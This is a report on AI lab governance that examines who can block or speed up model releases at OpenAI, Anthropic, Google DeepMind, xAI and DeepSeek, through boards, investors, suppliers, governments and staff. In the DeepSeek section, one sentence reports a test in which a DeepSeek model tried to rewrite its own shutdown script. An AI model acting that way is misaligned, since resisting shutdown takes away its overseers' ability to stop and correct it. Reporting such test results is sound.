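Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was an early donor, sued to change who controlled it. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men and undo the October 2025 restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Local News Matters reported that he also sought up to $134 billion from the defendants.

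In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not change the Foundation's powers or OpenAI's leadership. It also did not settle whether the restructuring had betrayed the charity, because it concerned the timing of the lawsuit.

A victory for Musk could have cost Altman his job and given the nonprofit more power, since the old structure let it manage the whole business. A successful appeal could make those outcomes possible again. For now, the attorneys general are much better placed than a former donor to challenge how the Foundation uses its control.

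### The planned share listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing. In September it ruled out listing that year, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company was prioritizing safety. By December it expected to list in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes also reported that OpenAI had lowered its fundraising targets after investors showed less interest than it had hoped for.

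Nothing in the California agreement ends the Foundation's powers when the company goes public. If the Foundation keeps its Class N stock, public shareholders will not appoint directors. They may also find it harder than today's investors do to remove a director, because many small shareholders never vote. If the two-thirds rule counts every share, removal would require the votes of 85% or more of the stock outside the Foundation, which would be close to impossible to get.

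The Foundation could still agree to weaker rights before a listing, for instance if large investors demanded a say over directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive. A public prospectus should make at least part of this clear. Anthropic had to file its charter and trust agreement with its prospectus, and OpenAI may have to file the contract that defines what the SSC can block.

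## Investors, suppliers and government customers

Investors do not choose most of the directors at OpenAI or Anthropic, but they can influence a release decision if the company needs something they could withhold, such as cash, computing power or access to customers. Anthropic gets all three from a few large firms. Its prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

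### Board seats and observers

An investor who puts in enough money can often negotiate a seat on the board, but on a board of seven, the investor's director needs three allies to win a vote. Managers at both companies approve most launches without a board vote, so the director would have to hear of a launch in time, get the board to take it up and then persuade a majority. Directors also owe their duties to the company, so they could not properly press for an early launch just because it suited the investor who elected them. At Anthropic, the founders' votes now control the seat that investors used to fill.

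Microsoft became a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board after Sam Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, which had surprised Microsoft. It gave up the role in July 2024, and Apple, which was reportedly about to become an observer too, decided against it, according to Fortune (2024). Data Center Dynamics reported from filings that Google had no vote, board seat or observer rights at Anthropic in 2025.

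An observer mainly gains information. Microsoft could have learned of a planned launch in time to object, but it would have needed some other means of getting OpenAI to act on the objection.

### Investor vetoes

A veto is stronger than a board seat because its holder can use it without anyone else's support, but it covers only the actions listed in the contract or charter. A veto could change a release decision only if that list included model launches or something a launch depends on, such as a large contract.

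Microsoft reportedly obtained a veto when it invested in OpenAI in 2019. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, wanted the company to promise that if another developer came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, OpenAI would stop competing and give that developer its resources. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by *The New Yorker*, reports that Amodei discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any such merger. Although the veto could not have forced OpenAI to launch a model, it could have kept OpenAI competing after its own leaders had decided to stop, which might have mattered more.

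Until September 2026, Anthropic's charter gave investors a weaker kind of veto, because certain decisions needed approval from either their director or 61% of the board. The list of those decisions was secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included releases.

### Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) announced that the public bought 1.127 billion ordinary Class A shares at $83 each when the company listed in November 2026. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, all in Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as Class A but no general vote.

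Seven companies also bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the listing. They were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, according to Zinner.

Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so they cannot help elect a director who wants faster launches. They can vote on a charter change only if the law gives their class its own vote. If their shares carried votes, the founders' Class F share would usually still outvote them. But if the founders could not agree, that share would follow the ordinary shareholders' votes, and Amazon and Google would hold more than a quarter of those votes. They would have even more power once the Class F share ended.

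According to Anthropic's registration statement, these shares generally gain votes if an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so such a buyer would have roughly a tenth of the general vote after purchasing Amazon's whole stake. Amazon could also threaten to sell in protest at a decision, which might lower the share price and upset employees who own stock. This protest would be expensive, since the stake was worth about $161 billion at the offer price.

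Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into more shares. Full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6%, but the notes cannot convert if that would take Amazon above a 12% ownership cap. (Its stake already exceeds 12%, so the cap presumably counts shares differently.) Amazon chose not to waive the cap for the listing, but it can do so whenever it likes, so the cap does little to protect Anthropic. Anthropic is better protected by the additional shares not having a general vote either.

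### Funding paid in stages

An investor can promise a large sum and pay it in parts as the company meets agreed targets. In April 2026, Google committed $10 billion to Anthropic at once and another $30 billion if it hit performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that its latest funding round included $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised. Amazon provided $5 billion of that, so the other $10 billion probably came from Google. At the end of June, $20 billion of Google's commitment was left. Google's purchase in the November private sale used another $10 billion, leaving $10 billion.

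*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the conditions on Anthropic's funding from Google, Amazon and AMD. Google's money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer payment if revenue falls short of the targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded them in the past. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic's computing capacity reaches certain milestones. AMD has promised up to $2.5 billion more as it delivers its chips and Anthropic puts them to use.

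Only Google's conditions give managers a direct financial reason to launch a model sooner. Suppose Anthropic were slightly short of a revenue target in March and had a new model waiting for more safety tests. Launching the model in March instead of June might secure Google's payment. Holding it back would not directly delay Amazon's payment, because Amazon could still install chips.

The incentive could change the decision only if Anthropic were close to a target and needed the cash. Outsiders cannot check how close it is because, as Rijo found, Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the contracts it published. Anthropic seems unlikely to need the cash for now, since it expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale, nearly twelve times what Google still had to offer.

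### Computing contracts

Anthropic's long-term commitments, which totaled $900.9 billion in November 2026, are far larger than its staged funding. Most are for computing and supporting infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of the total falls before the end of 2030. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total of $895.4 billion was subject to conditions or termination rights.

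The table combines the contract terms Zinner describes with the updated minimums from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
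| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | If Microsoft does the same; parts also end if it never delivers the capacity |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

The Google and Amazon minimums alone come to about $2.3 billion a month if spread evenly over their terms. The actual payments will be less even, because they are made only as the suppliers deliver capacity.

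A supplier could slow a release by holding back computing power, though it would find it much harder to force one this way. Anthropic warns investors that cloud companies may put their own needs first, or those of Anthropic's rivals in which they have invested. A severe shortage might force Anthropic to delay a model or offer it to fewer customers. A supplier that deliberately caused one would lose revenue and might break its contract.

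SpaceXAI probably has the strongest position of any single supplier. It belongs to SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models, and from spring 2027 it can cancel its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. Anthropic would then have three months to replace capacity that costs about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic has already bought computing power at short notice, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links such purchases to the company's move from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss in the third.

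But cancelling would cost SpaceX about $37 billion a year, roughly twice its 2025 revenue. Elon Musk would need a very strong desire to hurt Anthropic, or another customer ready to take the chips.

Broadcom's position is different because it leases equipment to Anthropic and can also lend it the money to pay the lease fees. Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of these fees by issuing notes to Broadcom at 9% interest, or 13% for notes issued during the contract's "Breach Period". This arrangement could worsen a financial crisis at Anthropic, but Broadcom would get a say over models only if Anthropic needed better terms and Broadcom asked for that say in return.

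As Zinner points out, the existence of these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. No public evidence links any of the contracts to a particular release decision.

### Distribution and Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

Many customers buy Claude, Anthropic's model, through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Lichtenberg reports that these sales brought in roughly 44% of the company's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A cloud company could refuse to list a new model or threaten to drop Claude. Its customers could switch to one of the other two or buy from Anthropic directly, but switching takes time and some might choose a competing model instead.

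An exclusive distributor has more power, because the developer has nowhere else to go. Microsoft was in this position for part of OpenAI's business until April 2026. The terms that Microsoft (2025) announced at the time of OpenAI's restructuring were much more restrictive than the amended ones that Microsoft (2026) published six months later:

| | October 2025 | April 2026, now in force |
|---|---|---|
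| Selling models to software developers | Only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, until AGI | Through any cloud, but OpenAI's products ship first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until experts verify AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Publishing weights | Permitted for models that meet capability criteria | Not mentioned |

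If Microsoft had declined to host a model under the old terms, OpenAI could have offered it in ChatGPT but could not have sold developers access through another cloud. Microsoft can now at most affect the timing of a release, because OpenAI's products go to Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". If Azure were not ready for a model, OpenAI might have to wait or argue that this exception applied.

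Until April, OpenAI could have ended its revenue payments to Microsoft by declaring that it had built AGI, if an expert panel agreed. Under the new terms, the payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has built AGI (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI therefore has less reason to overstate a model's capabilities, and Microsoft has less reason to dispute OpenAI's claims about them.

The term about publishing weights affects release decisions most directly. According to the 2025 announcement, OpenAI is "now able" to publish the weights of models that meet certain criteria, which implies that Microsoft could previously object. OpenAI had already published the weights of two models that August, perhaps with Microsoft's consent. Neither announcement gives the criteria or explains what happens to a model that fails them. If the restriction still applies, Microsoft may be able to block the only kind of release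 that nobody can reverse, though it would more likely do so to protect its sales than to protect the public.

#### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models, so it can also make its own release decisions. The two companies once had a joint body to review such decisions, the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) says that the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release, or before either company added it to another product.

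Microsoft reportedly ignored this procedure in 2022, when it tested GPT-4 on users in India through its Bing search engine. OpenAI had advised against the test and the board had not cleared it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes *The New Yorker*'s investigation. If the report is accurate, OpenAI's largest investor was able to release the model without putting pressure on OpenAI's managers, because it already had the model.

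Neither of Microsoft's announcements about the later agreements mentions the board or explains whether Microsoft could sell a model that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had halted. Microsoft's 2025 announcement mentions "appropriate safety guardrails" for models developed after AGI, without stating who decides what is appropriate. The committee's power over OpenAI's own launches may not extend to Microsoft's products. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the relevant clause.

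Microsoft would lose a lot from a serious quarrel with OpenAI. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. In 2025 OpenAI also agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Each company could badly damage the other, so threats from either side are less believable.

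### The Pentagon and the threat to stop buying

Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's computing bills are fixed, while its customers can mostly leave when they like. A customer can therefore threaten to stop buying, but the threat will change a decision only if the company would rather meet the customer's demand than lose the revenue.

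In early 2026 the United States Department of War, commonly called the Pentagon, wanted to be able to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. On 26 February Anthropic publicly refused to permit two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, in a letter that Anthropic received on 4 March. This went much further than cancelling a contract, because such a designation can also prevent defence contractors from using a supplier's products in their military work.

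The contract was worth up to $200 million. Even if the Pentagon had spent all of it in one year, it would have accounted for less than 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at $14 billion a year. The wider loss of business is harder to measure, since some contractors may have dropped Claude and others may never have bought it. Anthropic still grew, and its annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May, according to company figures collected in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

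Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for the company, finding that the actions "constituted unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment", which protects free speech, and that the government had denied Anthropic the process that the Fifth Amendment requires before such a penalty. A separate designation under another law was still before a federal appeals court in Washington in early September. The Pentagon could still choose not to buy from Anthropic, and it reaffirmed its ban on Mythos a week after the ruling.

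Anthropic passed this test by keeping its restrictions even though it lost a government customer. The test was made easier because the Pentagon supplied so little of its revenue and because giving in could have angered staff and other customers. The dispute was also about how a customer could use a model Anthropic already sold, so it is only indirect evidence about launch decisions. A cloud company that handles a large part of Anthropic's sales could make a much more serious threat.

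The government had more success when it used its legal powers. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disputed the grounds but turned the models off for every customer, presumably because it could not quickly tell who was a foreign national. They stayed off for 18 days, until the government lifted the controls. Mythos 5 then came back only for a group of American organisations. The United States may have no general law requiring permission before a launch, but export controls let the government undo much of a launch within days.

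### Whether spending commitments lead to faster releases

Critics of these deals argue that Anthropic needs a steady supply of new models to bring in revenue, because it has promised to pay for computing capacity years before it knows how much it can sell. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so even before paying staff, Anthropic has to keep growing to cover these commitments.

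At a conference in December 2025, Amodei acknowledged that buying too little capacity would send customers to competitors and buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. He said the company planned around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of possible outcomes. It is unclear from EconoTimes' account whether that forecast allows for a long pause on safety grounds.

However, Anthropic owes the minimum payments whether or not it launches a particular model. Launching in March rather than June would bring in extra revenue but leave the bills unchanged, and managers would want that revenue even without the commitments. The commitments add pressure mainly when cash is short, because a delay could then mean missing a payment. With $117 billion from the listing, Anthropic could pay these bills for more than a year without any revenue.

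Recent decisions fit this reasoning. Anthropic restricted Mythos in the same month that it agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September despite its enormous commitment to Azure. Large commitments evidently do not prevent a developer from giving up some revenue for a few months. Neither company has yet tried to do so for a year.

Anthropic's defenders can also point out that having many funders helps it resist a demand from any one of them, such as keeping a model off a rival's cloud. More than two dozen investors joined its May 2026 round, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete to supply it. If Amazon demanded an early launch, Anthropic could refuse and rely more on the other two. Having many funders is less protection when they all want the same thing. Every supplier earns more when Anthropic's customers use more computing power, so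 they can all favour rapid growth without any of them demanding it.

But their interests differ in some ways. Google sells its own Gemini models to many of the businesses that buy Claude, so a delayed Claude model could help Google as a competitor while hurting it as a shareholder and supplier. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she ran the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. An investor with such a conflict might press for caution at one time and speed at another, for reasons unrelated to safety.

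With many funders, any one of them is unlikely to be able to dictate a release. But the commitments make a long pause much harder to afford than a short one. If Anthropic stopped launching models for two or three years, customers would probably leave and the money from the listing would run out. Anthropic would then have to ask its suppliers to renegotiate or its investors for more cash, and they could require a new launch in return.

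## Labs owned by a parent company or funded by one backer

Parent companies own Google DeepMind and xAI, so neither lab has outside investors of its own. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had a single backer until 2026. Managers at these labs avoid much of the bargaining over money that Anthropic faces, but each lab has one owner who can overrule them on any release.

### What can bind an owner

A company that owns all of a subsidiary's shares can elect its whole board, dismiss any director and rewrite the bylaws. If a lab's ethics panel votes to hold back a model that the parent wants to sell, the parent can ask the lab's board to overrule the panel. If the directors refuse, the parent can usually replace them the same day by signing a written consent, and the new board can abolish the panel.

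An owner can give up control over release decisions only by giving someone else an enforceable right. It could issue a special share to an outside body, as Anthropic did with its trust, or sign an agreement with public officials, as OpenAI's nonprofit did with two attorneys general. It could also make a promise to the lab's sellers, but this is the weakest option because the sellers often go to work for the buyer and would have to sue their own employer to enforce it. The two sides can also drop the promise later without telling anyone.

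### DeepMind's attempt at autonomy

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, for $600 million in January 2014, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article about the sale. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, had spent much of 2013 negotiating terms under which the lab would operate as a separate entity. The deal included a promise of an ethics board.

Almost nothing about that board became public, so outsiders could not tell whether it had the right to block anything. The Guardian asked DeepMind for details more than once, but DeepMind declined to comment. In the same article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the secrecy and argued that a board concerned with long-term issues should be set up well rather than quickly. He could not think of another small group that had sold itself to a large company and created a way to make the buyer use its inventions ethically.

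DeepMind's managers spent years asking Google for more independence than the 2014 terms gave them. They wanted an independent legal structure for their sensitive research, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Singh (2021) writes in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that their options included a partial spin-out and a legal form used by nonprofit groups. Google called off the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

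Either option might have bound Google if it had given outsiders some of the votes. Google had little reason to agree, since it already owned the lab and was paying for its large losses. DeepMind had little to threaten except that its researchers might leave. A lab that wants a veto over its future owner has to get it into the sale contract. Hassabis was in a much stronger position to negotiate one in 2013, when DeepMind was also talking to Facebook about a sale.

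#### Who approves a Gemini release

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Hassabis runs the combined unit, which builds the Gemini models that Google puts into many of its products.

No public document appears to name the person who approves a Gemini launch. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, a group of senior staff, may be the internal governance body that reviews its most dangerous models. Hassabis answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and of its parent, Alphabet. Pichai could delay a launch, order one or dismiss Hassabis. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board. The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a narrow majority of the votes that elect the board. Outsiders cannot tell how often Pichai or the board steps in.

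A dispute over military work gives some idea of the lab's influence on its owner. Alex Turner, a former employee, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he sent Hassabis a proposal while trying to stop Google from selling its AI to the Pentagon without firm limits. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who had not acted on it when Google signed the deal. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a forum post from July 2026, argues that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen.

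Any such condition may have been unenforceable from the start, or the parties may have dropped it. The sale agreement would probably settle the question, but it is not public. A customer contract is also different from a model launch, and other people at Google may decide on launches.

### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, in February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). At those valuations, xAI's investors got a fifth of the combined company, so someone who had owned 10% of xAI now owned about 2% of the combined company and had correspondingly less influence over Grok.

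Elon Musk was chief executive of both SpaceX and xAI when SpaceX bought xAI (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*), so the purchase gave xAI a parent company without putting anyone new above him. SpaceX's directors can in principle stop a Grok release or dismiss Musk as chief executive, but he helps elect those directors with his voting shares. The employees xAI planned to put in charge of particular risks also work for him.

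xAI began in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. According to press reports in 2025, state records showed that it had given up this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. The contrast is embarrassing for Musk, but keeping the status would have made little difference after the sale to SpaceX. Under rules like Delaware's, only SpaceX, as the sole shareholder, could have sued xAI's directors over it, and SpaceX could simply replace them instead.

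Regulators are better placed than anyone inside xAI to force a change that Musk opposes. The company was already facing regulatory scrutiny because Grok had spread sexualised images, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

### DeepSeek's money and Liang's votes

Liang Wenfeng founded both DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer, which gave DeepSeek about $420 million in early funding and shared access to a computing cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In its first years, DeepSeek had no venture capitalists who could demand revenue or a launch date.

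This made DeepSeek independent of outside investors, but a lab without outside investors can still be controlled by one person, and DeepSeek's releases depended on Liang. No other shareholder could have stopped him from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. DeepSeek would also have needed a new backer if he had lost interest in AI or High-Flyer had lost its money.

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026. It raised about 50 billion yuan, including around 20 billion from Liang himself, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). A second round that autumn reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion. Its largest contributors were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

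Most of these investors do not own DeepSeek shares directly. They put their money into two partnerships, one for each round. A company called Hangzhou Chengce manages both, and Liang owns 99% of it, as Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* Hangzhou Chengce has only 0.0001% of the money in the newer partnership but still controls it. The investors in the partnerships have no votes in DeepSeek, according to Guo (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*

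The stakes below come from Chuanguan News' *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026), which reported the shareholders registered on 17 November.

| Shareholder | Stake | Who directs the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, an older partnership | 49.70% | Liang, who owns most of it |
| Liang himself | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, for second-round investors | 17.27% | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
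| Hangzhou Chengli, for first-round investors | 7.04% | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.39% | The fund, which is state-backed |

If every share carries one vote, Liang controls 99.6% of DeepSeek's votes. His economic stake is about 67.4%, according to IThome's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). He has a far larger share of the votes than Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta or the founders have at Anthropic, and shareholders could not vote him out against his will.

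#### The ethics committee

DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy requires one approval to offer a model on DeepSeek's own website and online services and a separate one to publish its weights. The second approval makes sense because the safety filters on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the downloaded model. In a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without such filters and 12% of the time with them.

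DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve publication of a model's weights if the model matches or surpasses the strongest open model in any of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when necessary, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

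The committee could stop a release that a product team wanted, but it could hardly stop one that Liang wanted, because he has the votes to replace the company's leaders and, through them, change the policy. DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full safety analyses for its strongest models, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the committee had been too lenient.

#### Reported state influence

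State-backed investors supplied about 27% of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round, up from 2% in the first, according to Zhidx's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. Their second-round investment bought roughly 4.6% of the company, nearly all of it without votes, so the state's shareholding gives it little formal power over releases.

Officials seem to have had more influence through chips. In August 2025, Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which officials had encouraged it to use. DeepSeek later optimised its V4 model for Huawei chips, "reportedly at Beijing's direction", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China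 chips, says CCTV account* reported that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV attributed V4's late release to the move to Chinese chips. That account has an obvious interest in presenting a delay as a national strategy. None of these reports describes an official ordering DeepSeek to hold back a finished model.

China's government may be gaining more direct power over model releases. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but the controls would cover transferring the technology abroad or running it on foreign servers. Publishing a model's weights lets people abroad download the model and run it on their own servers.

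A CCTV-linked account announced that DeepSeek had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls this state approval. Registration might only mean filing a form, whereas officials can refuse an approval. If officials can refuse registration, the Chinese government can directly block open-weight releases, a power DeepSeek's investors lack.

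### Who can say no at each lab

| | Google DeepMind | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a release | Hassabis, Pichai and Alphabet's board; an internal body in dangerous cases | Musk, or SpaceX's board | Liang; the ethics committee for some open weights; perhaps the Chinese government |
| Who can dismiss the lab's head | Pichai or Alphabet's board | SpaceX's board, which Musk's votes help to elect | Nobody without Liang's votes |
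| What an outsider can check | Alphabet's ownership and the safety framework | The terms of the sale and SpaceX's public filings | Registered shareholders and a summary of the risk policy |

Hassabis is the only one of the three who clearly reports to someone else. That makes it easier for a superior to stop a Google DeepMind release, although Pichai could use the same authority to hurry one. At all three companies, outsiders can trace ownership much more easily than they can trace how a particular model was approved.

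### The case for full ownership

A single owner makes it clear which company is responsible. If a Gemini model causes serious harm, Alphabet cannot blame a separate trust or foundation, and it has other large businesses that could suffer. At OpenAI, the chief executive, a safety committee and two boards could each claim that another should have acted. But people who know that Alphabet is responsible still can't tell from that which manager approved the launch.

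A rich parent can also keep funding a lab that earns little. Google covered DeepMind's losses for years, and SpaceX rescued a company that Bloomberg described as having billions of dollars in debt and little revenue. Delaying one model for six months would cost Alphabet a much smaller share of its income than it would cost Anthropic. But a parent might want a model ready by a fixed date for a new phone or search product.

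The third advantage is that a lab with a patient owner does not need to sell products early. After DeepSeek's sudden success in early 2025, Liang kept his staff on research instead of building a large consumer business. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* argues that DeepSeek lost staff and its lead over Chinese competitors because of this choice. The choice also became expensive, and Liang needed outside money, though he found a way to take it without giving investors votes. DeepSeek doubled the target for its second funding round partly because the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising, according to Zhidx, and it is reportedly preparing to list in Shanghai in 2027.

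## Staff pressure and the limits of a board's legal power

Even an owner with every vote needs people to build the models, and those people can leave. OpenAI's board had clear legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and did so on a Friday in November 2023. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back.

### Five days in November 2023

At the time, the nonprofit's six-member board governed all of OpenAI. Its independent directors owned no shares in the business, and no investor could vote them out.

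On Friday 17 November, four directors removed the other two, Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They also dismissed Altman as chief executive and gave his job to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. OpenAI (2023) said in a statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the board to do its work. It gave no examples. The board wanted Brockman to stay at the company, but he quit that day. Three others also left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

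Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported that talks to bring Altman back failed over the weekend. Murati supported his return. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, who threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman (*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*). The board had appointed two chief executives in three days, and neither fully backed its decision to remove Altman.

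By Monday Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team and promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. In a letter to the board, employees wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and that the staff might move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men (Neowin, *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*). By that evening 747 of the 770 employees had signed (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal and joined the threat to quit (Hetzner and Ivanova, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, 2023). Investors were considering legal action. The three remaining directors were still willing to test whether the staff would leave.

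The board gave way on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, kept his seat.

### Why the threat worked

Many employees had money at stake. They were waiting to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, in a deal that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion in an earlier sale. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors began to pull out of such purchases and considered writing the shares down to zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. The Thrive sale went ahead in February 2024, after Altman's return.

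Microsoft's job offer meant that employees risked little by signing the letter. If the board gave in, their shares would recover, and if it refused, they could work at Microsoft. The signers said only that they might leave, so some of the 747 might have stayed.

The signatures also do not show why employees signed. Some surely wanted to protect their shares, while others were loyal to Altman or angry that the board had explained so little. An employee who cared only about safety had no obvious reason to side with the directors, because they never told the staff that safety was the issue.

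Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI's board without any votes. According to Matteo Gatti's review for Jotwell, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita observed that hiring Altman and his team would have been much like buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power. The directors could have kept legal control of the company but been left with few staff and an unhappy supplier.

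### What the episode shows about release decisions

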